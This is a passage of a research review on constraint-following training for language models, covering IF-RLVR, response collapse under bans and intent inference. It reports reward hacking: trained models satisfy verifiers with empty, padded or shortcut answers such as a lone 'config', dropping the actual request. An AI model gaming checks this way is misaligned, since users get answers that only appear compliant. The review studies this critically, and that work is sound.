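The empty answer gets the same push as the good one, while six helpful answers become less likely.

A tie in reward would not by itself favour empty answers, but they are often less likely to break a constraint. If a model had a 0.2% chance of breaking a ban on commas at each word, a 300-word answer would pass about 55% of the time and a 30-word answer about 94%. Over many groups, the short answers would receive positive advantages more often. Once all eight responses in a group pass, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to restore the missing content. A minimum length instead rewards padding. This account is an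 inference from how the reward is calculated, but it fits the experimental results.

### Better scores, worse answers

IF-RLVR raised the Tülu 3 model's IFBench score by 19 points but lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues found changes of at most 2.3 points on tests of school maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The model seems to have kept most of what it knew but become worse at giving answers that a judge preferred. AlpacaEval's instructions have no added constraints, so the drop came from a worse way of answering in general, not from giving up quality to satisfy a constraint.

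The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts. They removed the constraints from the prompts it saw, so that it rated only how well each answer served the request. On both benchmarks, it gave higher ratings to the model's answers from before IF-RLVR than to those from after.

One of their examples is a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. They write that many models would put the recipe first, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to put the constraint first. It is possible to do both, at least roughly:

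> Whisk yolks with sugar. Fold in mascarpone. Dip ladyfingers into espresso, layer everything, dust cocoa on top, chill overnight.

That outline is usable, although it has no quantities and a beginner would want more. A list of nineteen unrelated words would receive the same reward.

Released models also differed in whether they prioritized the constraints or the request. Among four that Pyatkin and colleagues compared, Tülu 3 70B's success on constraints correlated most strongly with high ratings for answering the request. The correlation was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that it tended to satisfy constraints at the request's expense. These correlations are within each model's answers, so they can't show which part of the training was responsible.

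The most extreme example is the flower-shop problem, which requires at least 972 words and certain keywords. The trained model's answer keeps repeating "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold. It does no arithmetic and never suggests a price cut, though the best cut is 19.6 yuan per pot. The model padded its answer, whereas a maximum length would have rewarded a shorter one.

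Nvidia's developers ran into the same problem in early experiments, when a reward based only on a verifier lowered scores on ArenaHard, a test in which a judge model assesses answers to difficult requests. *Nemotron-Cascade* explains this with the example of a request for a summary within 300 words, where a badly written summary can earn full reward. With safeguards, the developers limited the drop on ArenaHard to between 2.1 and 3.6 points.

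They found that the reverse also happens. Before IF-RLVR, they had trained the models with a reward that predicts which answers people prefer. This raised the ArenaHard scores of two 8-billion-parameter models by 18 and 20 points and cut their IFEval scores by about 21 points. So the verifier and preference rewards each improved what they measured but worsened something they didn't. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia runs the constraint training first and relies on later preference training to recover what was lost.

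### Leading models and controlled runs

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in leading models that people already use. They had the models answer IFBench requests with and without the added constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the quality of the answers, and the researchers averaged their ratings. All the models scored highly without the constraints. Scores fell when the constraints were added, and they fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

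In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. Given the request alone, it wrote a full explanation that was rated 9.33 out of 10. With the constraint, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier but was rated 2.00.

Models from different developers vary in too many ways for this to show that IF-RLVR is the cause. The OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison, because the Allen Institute for AI released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later model satisfied more constraints and gave worse answers. But constraints were only one part of that training, so other parts may have contributed.

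To isolate the effect, Yoon and colleagues trained models with IF-RLVR and nothing else. They used two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. These are the runs behind the 18-point average gain on IFBench described in the previous section. Over the same runs, average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, and it fell in all five cases. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, changed as follows:

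| Measure on IFBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (%) | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality (out of 10) | 3.98 | 2.16 |
| Average length (tokens) | 485 | 152 |
| Average log-probability per token, given the request alone | −1.50 | −5.91 |

The last row estimates the term that the verifier reward leaves out. Shown only the request, the original model gave tokens in its own answers a typical probability of about 22%, compared with 0.3% for tokens in the trained model's answers. This is a rough guide to quality, since a good answer with an emoji after every sentence would also score low, and repetitive text can score well even when it is useless.

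One request in the test was for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B defined all four but ignored the format. After training, it used the format but listed the four words without defining them, even though the format allows definitions.

The effort of meeting difficult constraints probably explains some of the drop in quality. On prompts where a model failed the constraint before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both times. One of these requests was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The original model met the limit with a clear explanation that was rated 7, while the trained model replied with only the word "config".

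The losses were largest for constraints on word choice, which were hardest for the original models. These constraints also brought the largest gains in satisfaction and a marked drop in response length. One would expect this if writing a shorter response is an easy way to satisfy a hard constraint.

Results on the three rubric benchmarks from the previous section were more mixed. IF-RLVR beat the original model in 14 of 45 comparisons. Nine of those 14 came from the two models that reasoned before answering, so reasoning may offer some protection. One of the benchmarks, ComplexBench, scores format and utility separately, where utility covers whether an answer is useful and factually right. Format scores rose for four of the five models, but utility scores fell for all five, by 0.7 to 10.2 points.

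### How far to trust the judges

Most of these quality scores come from language models, and neither Pyatkin and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues report human ratings. Both teams used the same rating prompt, whose criteria include depth and creativity. Scoring for depth will penalize short answers, including some that are short for good reason.

The judge also doesn't see the constraint. One IFBench constraint is to choose from a list of options and give no explanation. A one-word reply is then correct, but it looks inadequate to a judge that sees only the question. A few constraints prevent the model from answering at all. One requires it to repeat the request with the first word changed and *not* answer it, so full compliance guarantees a very low score for answering. Some of the conflict between satisfaction and quality is therefore built into the benchmark, and the comparison between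 leading models probably overstates how much they neglect requests.

This objection is weaker against the other results. AlpacaEval has no added constraints for the judge to miss. On prompts where a model passed both before and after training, the constraint was the same both times, and the model had met it with a better answer before training. Readers can also see without a judge that "config" doesn't explain a function. IF-RLVR therefore seems to make answers worse, though the exact size of the drop on a ten-point scale seems uncertain.

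### What happens to maths

Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, tested whether IF-RLVR also affects how models solve maths problems. They trained two Qwen models on the IFTrain constraints, rewarding only responses that met every constraint. They then gave the models competition problems without constraints.

Before training, the models often began with phrases like "To solve" or "Let's" and worked through the steps. As training went on, they increasingly began with the answer, and by the end the most likely first word was "Answer". The openings that became most likely after training had average probabilities of only 1.9% and 0.4% in the original models. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share that the model got wrong in every attempt rose from 20.3% to 64.1%.

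The first few words of a response seem to account for a good part of the trained models' loss in maths, so the problem is one of habit as much as ability. When Wei and colleagues forced the two trained models to begin in their original style, both became more likely to find a correct answer within 32 attempts. The reverse test was less clear, since forcing the untrained models to begin with the answer hurt one but not the other.

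The habit also matters for later training. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one, and GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong attempts. When the researchers followed IF-RLVR with maths training, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. The model had improved by then, but it had very little left to learn from. The paper calls this "support reshaping", meaning that training on one reward can make successful answers for a later one too rare to find.

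The same study offers more direct evidence of neglect. A judge model classified responses to constraint-following prompts by whether they had real content or relied on shortcuts, such as very brief text or many placeholders. Shortcuts rose from 4.5% of responses before training to 40.1% at the end. Of the final model's responses that passed the verifier, 73.5% were shortcuts, so by this measure most of the responses that met the constraints were of little use.

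But another of its results is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply neglect the request. The benchmarks MathIF and ReasonIF add constraints to maths and reasoning questions, so a response can be correct, compliant, both or neither.

| Benchmark and model | Correct (%) | Meets the constraints (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, before | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| MathIF, after IF-RLVR | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 |
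| ReasonIF, before | 46.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| ReasonIF, after IF-RLVR | 43.8 | 39.1 | 17.1 |

The share of responses that were both correct and compliant rose by more than half on each benchmark, which would not have happened if the model had learned only to produce empty text that passes the verifier. Among compliant responses, the proportion that were correct fell slightly, from 38% to 34% on MathIF and from 46% to 44% on ReasonIF.

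Correctness may have held up here, and not on the competition problems, because the benchmarks include much easier questions. Terse writing also probably does less harm to short, definite answers than to explanations. The models came from separate, longer training runs, and Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so some of the difference may be due to variation between runs.

### Multi-constraint data without a verifier reward

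In *From Complex to Simple*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make the best case that constraint data can help with ordinary requests. They added constraints of the IFEval types to 1,467 seed instructions, usually three to five each. Llama 2 13B Chat answered the instructions, scripts found the constraints each response had missed, and GPT-3.5 corrected those failures one at a time. About 35% of the corrected responses met every constraint, compared with 22% when GPT-3.5 wrote responses from scratch.

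The researchers then trained the Llama model with SFT on the corrected responses and, separately, with DPO combined with SFT, using the uncorrected and partly corrected drafts as the worse responses. They tested both versions on IFEval and three collections of general instructions. One of these collections was AlpacaEval, which they scored with a rating prompt instead of the usual win rate.

| Model | IFEval (%) | General instructions (average rating) |
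|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 29.9 | 7.65 |
| After SFT | 46.2 | 8.28 |
| After DPO with SFT | 48.2 | 8.21 |

Unlike IF-RLVR, both kinds of training improved constraint following and general answers together. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within a point of the original model's.

He and colleagues mixed 10,000 ShareGPT conversations into the training data, almost seven for every constrained instruction, to stop the model from forgetting its general skills. Those conversations contain ChatGPT's answers to real users, which could easily have improved an older Llama model on their own. The study has no model trained only on the ShareGPT data, so nobody can tell how much of the gain in general quality came from the constraints.

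Another of their experiments does hold the ShareGPT data constant, and compares training on instructions that mostly have one constraint with training on instructions that mostly have more than three. On FollowBench, each of the two models scored about 3 points higher when trained on the multi-constraint data. But the larger gains were on instructions with up to three constraints, and one model did clearly worse on those with four. FollowBench also measures constraint following, so this experiment can't show whether the quality of ordinary answers changed.

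The result is still believable because each response began as an attempt to answer the request, and the corrections changed only the parts that broke a constraint. An empty answer was therefore unlikely to become a training example. CRAB's responses were also written before their constraints, and its final model scored slightly higher than Conifer's on AlpacaEval.

### Is the data or the reward to blame?

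The prompts and constraints alone can't have caused the loss in answer quality, since models trained on them with a different reward largely avoided it. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general answer quality, Tülu 3 scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5% and well above the 21.3% it reached with the verifier alone. When Yoon and colleagues trained their five models on the same 95,373 prompts with a modified reward, CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59 instead of falling to 2.96.

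The Russian experiments by Tsymboi and colleagues support the same conclusion. DPO on their constraint data made responses about 1.5 times as long and did not improve constraint following. With GRPO on the same data and only the verifier as reward, responses became much shorter as the reward rose. After they added a penalty for poor answers that pass the verifier, the larger model's score on a Russian test of general chat rose from 92.5 to 94.9, but its score on the company's own tasks fell from 66.0 to 64.3.

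Changing the reward lowered scores for following constraints in the first two studies. With the quality reward, Tülu 3 reached 30% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the verifier alone. CALIF's average was 34.6%, compared with 44.9%. Part of that difference isn't a real loss, because answers like "config" count towards the higher scores. A simpler way to protect quality is to strengthen the penalty that reinforcement learning often includes for moving away from the starting model. When Yoon and colleagues made this penalty strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its original level, constraint satisfaction rose by less than a point.

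How much a model gains by neglecting the request still depends on the data. A model can easily explain vaccination in 80 words, so it gains little by writing something empty. Solving a pricing problem while working in "shoulder" and "interview" is much harder, and dropping the problem makes the task far easier. Three of IFTrain's 29 constraint types even require the model to copy text instead of carrying out the request. Ignoring the request is correct on those prompts, and the model may carry the habit over to others. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report a run without these types, so the types' effect is unknown.

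The converse of the experiments above is still missing. It would keep the verifier-only reward but replace the contrived constraints with ones that real users attached to their own requests. If quality still fell as far, the reward would account for nearly all of the damage. If quality fell much less, developers could prevent a good part of the damage by choosing constraints that suit the request.

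## Is constraint training the cause, or instruction tuning in general?

A language model may write worse answers under a constraint even if it was never trained on constraints. That could explain why leading models gave worse answers when the prompt included IFBench constraints. It can't explain why IF-RLVR also worsened answers to requests without constraints.

The broader explanation is that good answers become fragile because of instruction tuning in general, meaning all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither trained a model on constraints.

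### Eight small bans

For *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 prompts asking for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. They added one of eight bans to each prompt. The bans were on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", linking words such as "however", commas and colons together, and commas and lists together.

When asked how vaccines work, Qwen2.5-7B answered in 402 words, with seven numbered steps. When also told not to use "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

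A judge model saw the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The loss is

loss = (unconstrained rating − constrained rating) / unconstrained rating

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rating fell from 8.89 to 6.59, a loss of 25.9%. All seven tuned models lost ground with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Loss of comprehensiveness (%) | Unconstrained answer rated higher (%) |
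|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.7 | 99.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 37.7 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 99.7 |

The paper reports a range of 14% to 48% because a second judge put Mistral's loss at 14.2%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call the effect "constraint-induced response collapse". The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

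Unlike the quality scores for IF-RLVR, these scores are supported by human ratings. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer was constrained. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen2.5, close to the judge's figures. Their ratings for correctness fell less, by 6% to 22%.

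The measured loss depends on the judging method. Llama's average loss was 3.5% when a judge rated each answer alone and 23.4% when the same judge saw the answers in pairs. A judge that sees only a short, fluent answer may miss what it leaves out. But seeing a fuller answer beside it could make the judge too harsh, so the true loss may lie between the two figures.

People rarely need an explanation without commas, but more ordinary constraints had similar effects. When Qwen2.5 was told to skip greetings such as "Certainly!" and start with the substance, its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and their comprehensiveness fell by 40%. The same instruction reduced comprehensiveness by 18% for Llama 3.1 8B. A request for a formal tone reduced it by 20% for Qwen2.5 and 13% for Llama. A model might treat a ban on greetings as a request for a brief answer, but the study didn't test this.

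### Did half the facts disappear?

A shorter answer can contain the same information, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also counted facts. For eight of the prompts, they used GPT-4o to list the factual claims in the unconstrained answer and check which of them appeared in the constrained one. On average, 49.8% of the claims did.

That figure probably overstates the loss, because two unconstrained answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims, and the study has no such comparison. When lists were banned, Mistral's answers contained just 59% of the original claims, but they were slightly longer than usual and GPT-4o rated them only 3% less comprehensive. Much of the other 41% was probably replaced by different material. The human ratings are better evidence that the answers lost substance.

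### Base models lost less

The case that instruction tuning is the cause relies on a comparison with base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gave three base models the same prompts and bans.

| Model family | Change in comprehensiveness, base model (%) | Change in comprehensiveness, tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7 | −48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8 | −26 |
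| Mistral 7B | −11 | −17 |

They conclude that base models show no systematic loss and that tuning causes the collapse. In their account, tuning teaches a model a few templates for good answers, such as a greeting followed by a numbered list with bold headings. If a constraint bans part of a template, the model has no other way to write a full answer, so it writes a minimal one.

The contrast is large for Qwen and much weaker for the other two families. With "the" banned, the Llama base model lost 23% and its tuned version 24%. The Mistral base model lost more than its tuned version, 24% against 20%. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers averaged about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models.

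A more serious gap in the comparison is that the paper reports how often two of the tuned models obeyed the bans, but not how often the base models did. A base model that ignored a ban on commas would show no loss and so look robust. Base models have had little training in following instructions, so ignored bans could explain a good part of the difference.

### Is it a failure of planning?

The tuned models could write longer answers under the bans if they worked in two steps. For ten prompts and two bans, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had each model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to obey the ban. The table shows how much of the first answer's length the rewrite kept.

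| Model | Ban in the original prompt (%) | Answer first, then rewrite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 59 |

Qwen's rewritten vaccine answer had 323 words and kept all seven steps. The researchers therefore call the collapse a planning failure, since the models can write a full answer under the ban but don't plan one.

For Llama and Mistral, this shows that long answers are possible under the bans. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the rewriting prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive and the original prompt did not. A single prompt with both the ban and that reminder might have recovered some of the length. The test also did not measure answer quality.

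A second piece of evidence comes from the models' internal states. The researchers trained a simple predictor to estimate an answer's length from the model's state at the end of the prompt. For five tuned models, the predictor explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. For two base models, it did worse than always guessing the average.

But only some of the prompts contained bans. If a ban reliably cuts a model's answers by half or more, a predictor can do well just by detecting the ban. The result shows that tuned models register the ban and that answer length depends on it, which the lengths already suggested.

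Meeting a constraint may also use up ability that the task needs. Fan (2026) tested this in *Capacity, Not Format* with hard maths problems and JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 88.7% of the problems when it could reason freely, 80.7% when a long prompt asked for the JSON's contents in ordinary prose, and 52.5% when it had to write the JSON. Haiku's loss came largely from running out of space, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the space. Reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every condition.

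Instruction-tuned models don't always lose accuracy when they have to follow a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten tuned models to answer reasoning questions in JSON and three other formats. The six open-weight models each lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average when only the prompt enforced the format. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano all did slightly better with the formats than without. Haiku probably did better here than in Fan's tests because the problems were easier and the formats simpler.

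It is unclear why those three models resisted the loss, since their developers haven't published their training data. They may have had more constraint training, better constraint training or more spare capacity. Prompt wording can also distort such comparisons. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied software that blocks any token that would break a format, and traced most of the apparent harm to prompts and output formats that weren't equivalent.

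### More constraint training as a remedy

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that developers train models on more varied constraints, so that a good answer no longer depends on one template. Their suggestion would make constraint-augmented data part of the solution, but they did not test it.

Whether constraint training would help depends on what it rewards. A verifier that only checks for the word "the" would reward Qwen's 55-word paragraph about vaccines as highly as its 323-word rewrite. SFT on the longer answer would instead train the model to give thorough answers without "the", and the two-step method could supply many such examples.

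OLMo 3 7B offers a partial check, because it is the only one of the seven models with fully open training data. According to *Olmo 3*, it met constraints at every stage of its training after pretraining:

| Stage | Prompts with constraints | Share of the stage's prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT of the reasoning model it started from | 358,915 | 16 |
| Its own SFT | 136,833 | 6 |
| DPO | 41,724 | 16 |
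| Reinforcement learning | 38,000 | 22 |

Some of the constraints in the last stage came from IFEval's list, which includes a ban on commas, so the model had probably been trained on one of the eight bans. It still lost 37.7% of its comprehensiveness overall. A large amount of constraint training therefore does not by itself prevent the collapse.

This doesn't show that constraint training caused the collapse. Nobody trained the same model without the constraint data, and that version might have lost 25% or 50%. Comparing OLMo with the other six models doesn't help, because they differ in their pretraining, their developers and nearly everything else. The study didn't test OLMo's base model, but even that comparison would have measured the effect of all the tuning, of which constraints were a modest part.

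Two other features of OLMo's training make the cause harder to identify. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded good answers to about 50,000 general prompts, which may have limited the damage. During DPO, the developers limited how much longer the preferred response could be than the rejected one, to curb the model's tendency to write long answers. This may have made the model more likely to fall back on short answers.

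*Olmo 3* includes small SFT experiments with and without extra constraint data. Adding this data to a mix of reasoning examples raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0% to 34.2%, though other kinds of data gave similar gains. Adding it to a mix for a model that answers directly left the score almost unchanged, moving it from 5.8% to 5.5%. In these runs, constraint data did no clear harm to ordinary answers. *Olmo 3* did not measure the quality of answers written under a constraint, which is where the collapse appears.

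### Constraints the model had already met

The bans in the first study could make a task harder. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoided much of this problem by using constraints that the model had already satisfied. Several of the researchers had earlier developed constraint back-translation, and they put it to a new use here.

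They gave 21 models about 2,500 problems in maths, coding and questions that require several facts. Whenever a model solved a problem, they derived five constraints from its own correct answer, covering its length, keywords, style, structure and method. They then gave the model the same problem with those constraints added. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of problems that the model still solves:

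SustainScore = [*J*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + *J*(*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ)] / *m*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the problems that the model solved without constraints, and each *y* is the model's new response to one of them. *J* is 1 if the response solves the problem and 0 otherwise. A model that still solved every problem with the constraints added would score 100%.

| Model | Maths (%) | Multi-step questions (%) | Code (%) | Average (%) |
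|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people owned. Its constraints included writing at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

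Some of the coding failures are different. One problem specified a function's name, and an added constraint required a function or variable name to include "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct logic but renamed the function, so the automatic test failed. It could have met both requirements by putting "close" in a variable name.

Any change to a prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so Qi and colleagues also padded the maths problems with extra wording instead of constraints, making them as long as the constrained versions. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with constraints.

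On average, the six models lost 5.4 points with padding and 10.6 with constraints. The researchers call the drop from padding negligible, but it is about half the drop with constraints. The constraints did have an effect of their own, but at least in maths, it was about half as large as the headline scores suggest.

Another test varied the number of required keywords from one to 16, all taken from the model's earlier correct solution. Across eight models, the responses satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints on average, while success on the maths problems averaged 84%. Most of the decline in maths success came with the first five keywords, and a benchmark that checked only for keywords would not have detected it.

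Three changes to the prompt gave no consistent improvement: putting the constraints first, telling the model to put the correct solution first, and telling it to think before writing. Telling GLM-Z1-32B to think first lowered its score from 89.9% to 77.9%.

### Attention to constraints

Qi and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. At each step they found the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention, and calculated

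attention score = share of that set that comes from constraints / share of all tokens that comes from constraints

A score of 2 means that constraint tokens are twice as common in the set as in the text overall. Across seven models working on maths problems, failed responses had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

The link between attention to constraints and wrong answers is a correlation. Attending to the constraints might distract a model from the problem, but a model might also attend to them more after it has made a mistake. Difficult problems could cause both the errors and the extra attention. To test for a cause, researchers would have to reduce attention to the constraint tokens during a response and check whether the model gets more answers right. Qi and colleagues did not run this test, and they present distraction only as a plausible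 explanation.

### What the training comparison measures

The study also compares models that share a base model but were trained differently. Those trained with reinforcement learning on maths had higher SustainScores than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Those trained by SFT on long chains of reasoning mostly had slightly lower scores, though in the Llama family the drop was 12 points.

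It would be easy to read this as evidence that reinforcement learning protects models from interference. But a response counts as a success if it solves the problem, whether or not it meets the constraints, so a model can score well by ignoring them. The IFEval scores suggest that some of the maths-trained models did:

| Base model | IFEval, ordinary tuning → maths training (%) | SustainScore in maths, ordinary tuning → maths training (%) |
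|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.8 → 29.0 | 65.3 → 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.4 → 52.8 | 92.8 → 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.7 → 83.6 | 90.3 → 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 → 82.6 | 87.2 → 88.0 |

The two models with the largest gains in SustainScore had also become far worse at following constraints. The models whose IFEval scores held up gained under 2 points. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and the models came from different developers and initially solved different sets of problems. The maths training also used a different reward from IF-RLVR, so the comparison can't show what constraint training would do.

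### The missing experiment

Both studies show that adding a constraint to a prompt can make a tuned model's answer worse, but not how much of that effect comes from constraint-augmented data. By 2024 developers were already putting constraints into their tuning data, so "instruction tuning in general" may include an unknown amount of constraint training. Comparing base and tuned models therefore doesn't separate the effect of constraint training from that of other instruction tuning.

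To separate them, researchers would tune two copies of the same base model. One would learn from constraint-augmented instructions, and the other from the same requests without the constraints. The same model would write the responses for both, and everything else would stay equal. Each copy would then answer new requests with and without a constraint, which gives four average quality scores:

effect of constraint data = (*Q*₁ with constraint − *Q*₁ without) − (*Q*₀ with constraint − *Q*₀ without)

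*Q*₁ is the quality of the copy trained on constraints, and *Q*₀ is the quality of the copy trained without them. Suppose adding a constraint to the prompt lowers *Q*₀ from 8 to 6 and *Q*₁ from 8 to 5. The effect is then −1, so constraint training made the drop one point larger. If *Q*₁ had fallen only to 7, the effect would be +1, and the proposed remedy would have worked.

The researchers would also have to report how often each copy obeyed the constraint, since a copy could keep its quality by ignoring it. They could test whether the effect depends on the kind of training by repeating the comparison with a verifier-only reward and with SFT on full, compliant answers.

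Much of the material for testing this already exists. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI ran reinforcement learning directly on one base model, with separate runs for constraints, maths, code and a mixture that included general chat. It released the data and code. Testing models from the constraint run and the mixed run with the eight bans would be an easy first step, although those runs differ in their tasks as well as in whether they include constraints.

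## Does it weaken a model's grasp of what a person meant?

Nobody has shown that training on added constraints weakens a model's grasp of what a person meant. Some weakening is plausible, because this training does little to teach a model to consider why a constraint is there. But the main studies of how models handle unstated intent did not compare models by their training data. In those studies, models were usually good at working out what a person meant but less reliable at acting on it.

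### Three abilities that can come apart

Suppose a parent writes, "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old. Her appointment is tomorrow. Don't use the word 'needle'." The parent gives no reason for the ban but probably wants to avoid frightening the child. A purposive reading of this message takes three abilities:

- **Inferring the purpose:** The model works out that the child should stay calm.
- **Acting on it:** The model adds something reassuring, such as that the injection takes only a second or two.
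- **Letting it govern the constraint:** The model also avoids "syringe" and "a sharp metal point", which the wording allows but the purpose rules out.

A model could explain exactly why a parent might ban the word "needle" and still write that the nurse will push a sharp metal point into the child's arm. The purpose of a constraint can also make it looser. If the parent had asked for a bedtime story set in a forest as well, the reason for the ban would not apply to pine needles, but a program that searches for the word would still flag them.

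The response quality ratings in the IF-RLVR experiments don't directly measure any of these abilities. The judges didn't see the constraints, so they wouldn't have known about a ban on "needle" and might have given full marks to the response that mentioned a sharp metal point. A low rating doesn't prove misunderstanding either, since the model that replied "config" when asked to explain some code may have understood what the person wanted.

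### The argument from purposeless constraints

The worry about constraint training can be set out in four steps:

1. Many added constraints have no purpose. A template attaches them to requests at random, as with the flower seller who had to use the word "shoulder".
2. Training favours responses that meet a constraint, whether or not it has a point.
3. Models pick up regularities in their training data, including ones that nobody meant to teach.
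4. A model may therefore learn that a constraint's force doesn't depend on its reason, and treat real people's constraints the same way.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how developers make much of the data, although some pipelines try to match constraints to requests. Step 3 is true in general but doesn't predict which regularities a model will learn. Step 4 is an inference that no experiment has tested.

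The second step is easiest to see in IF-RLVR. Let *u* be the person's reason for a constraint. With one constraint, the reward is

reward(*x*, *c*, *u*, *y*) = *v*(*c*, *y*)

The reason for a constraint, *u*, does not affect the reward. One parent might ban "needle" because their child is scared of needles, and another because the text is for a guessing game in which "needle" is the answer. Any given response would earn the same reward in both cases, so a model can get full reward without working out the reason.

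That leaves purpose unrewarded, but training punishes a reading based on purpose only when it is looser than the literal constraint. A model that avoids "syringe" as well as "needle" still passes the verifier, so its stricter reading is neither rewarded nor punished. A model that mentions pine needles fails, and training makes it less likely to do so again, even if it had a good reason to relax the constraint. Stricter readings depend on the model's existing habits, which could fade if they make another constraint harder to meet.

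SFT has a similar gap. Pipelines with verifiers discard example responses that fail the checks, so the data contain no deliberate examples of a good answer that departs from a constraint's wording because the reason for the constraint doesn't apply. This is true even of pipelines such as AutoIF that also score helpfulness.

### Replies to the argument

An explicit constraint is often the best evidence a model has of a person's purpose, because people state limits so that nobody has to guess. A model that knew nothing about video platforms could still give the professional who needed video titles of at most 100 characters what they wanted by counting characters. Literal compliance goes wrong only when the wording of a constraint doesn't match its purpose, and the surveys of real users' constraints didn't measure how often that happens.

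Models also train on plenty of ordinary requests. Most of the SFT prompts in *Olmo 3*, for example, came from outside the constraint data. To answer "Give three tips for staying healthy" well, a model has to guess what sort of tips the person could use. This practice should help preserve a model's ability to infer a person's purpose and act on it. It probably does less for the ability to apply a constraint in light of the reason for it, because ordinary requests have no added constraints.

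A model that ignores stated limits doesn't serve the people who set them. If someone tells an agent to spend at most $50, they don't want it to treat the limit as a rough guide. People often have reasons they don't mention, and a model that can't infer the reason should usually follow the wording. Teaching models to accept odd instructions without an explanation is therefore partly desirable.

A narrower worry remains. Following the wording is sensible when the reason for a constraint is unknown, but training rewards it just as much when the reason is obvious and plainly doesn't apply. If constraint data do any harm here, it should be easiest to find in messages that make the reason clear.

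### Recognizing intent without acting on it

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside six small open models for signs that they represented what a person wanted. Each test message shared something the person had made, in wording such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Each of the 60 objects had two versions, which differed only in the text before this message. In one, the person expressed pride in the work, which called for recognition. In the other, the person asked for blunt criticism.

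Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state just before it replies, to tell the two versions apart. On phrasings not used in its training, the probe was 100% accurate in all six models, while a classifier based only on the words did no better than chance. In a harder test, the person never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe was still 87% to 95% accurate, but the word-based classifier reached 65%, so vocabulary explains some of the result.

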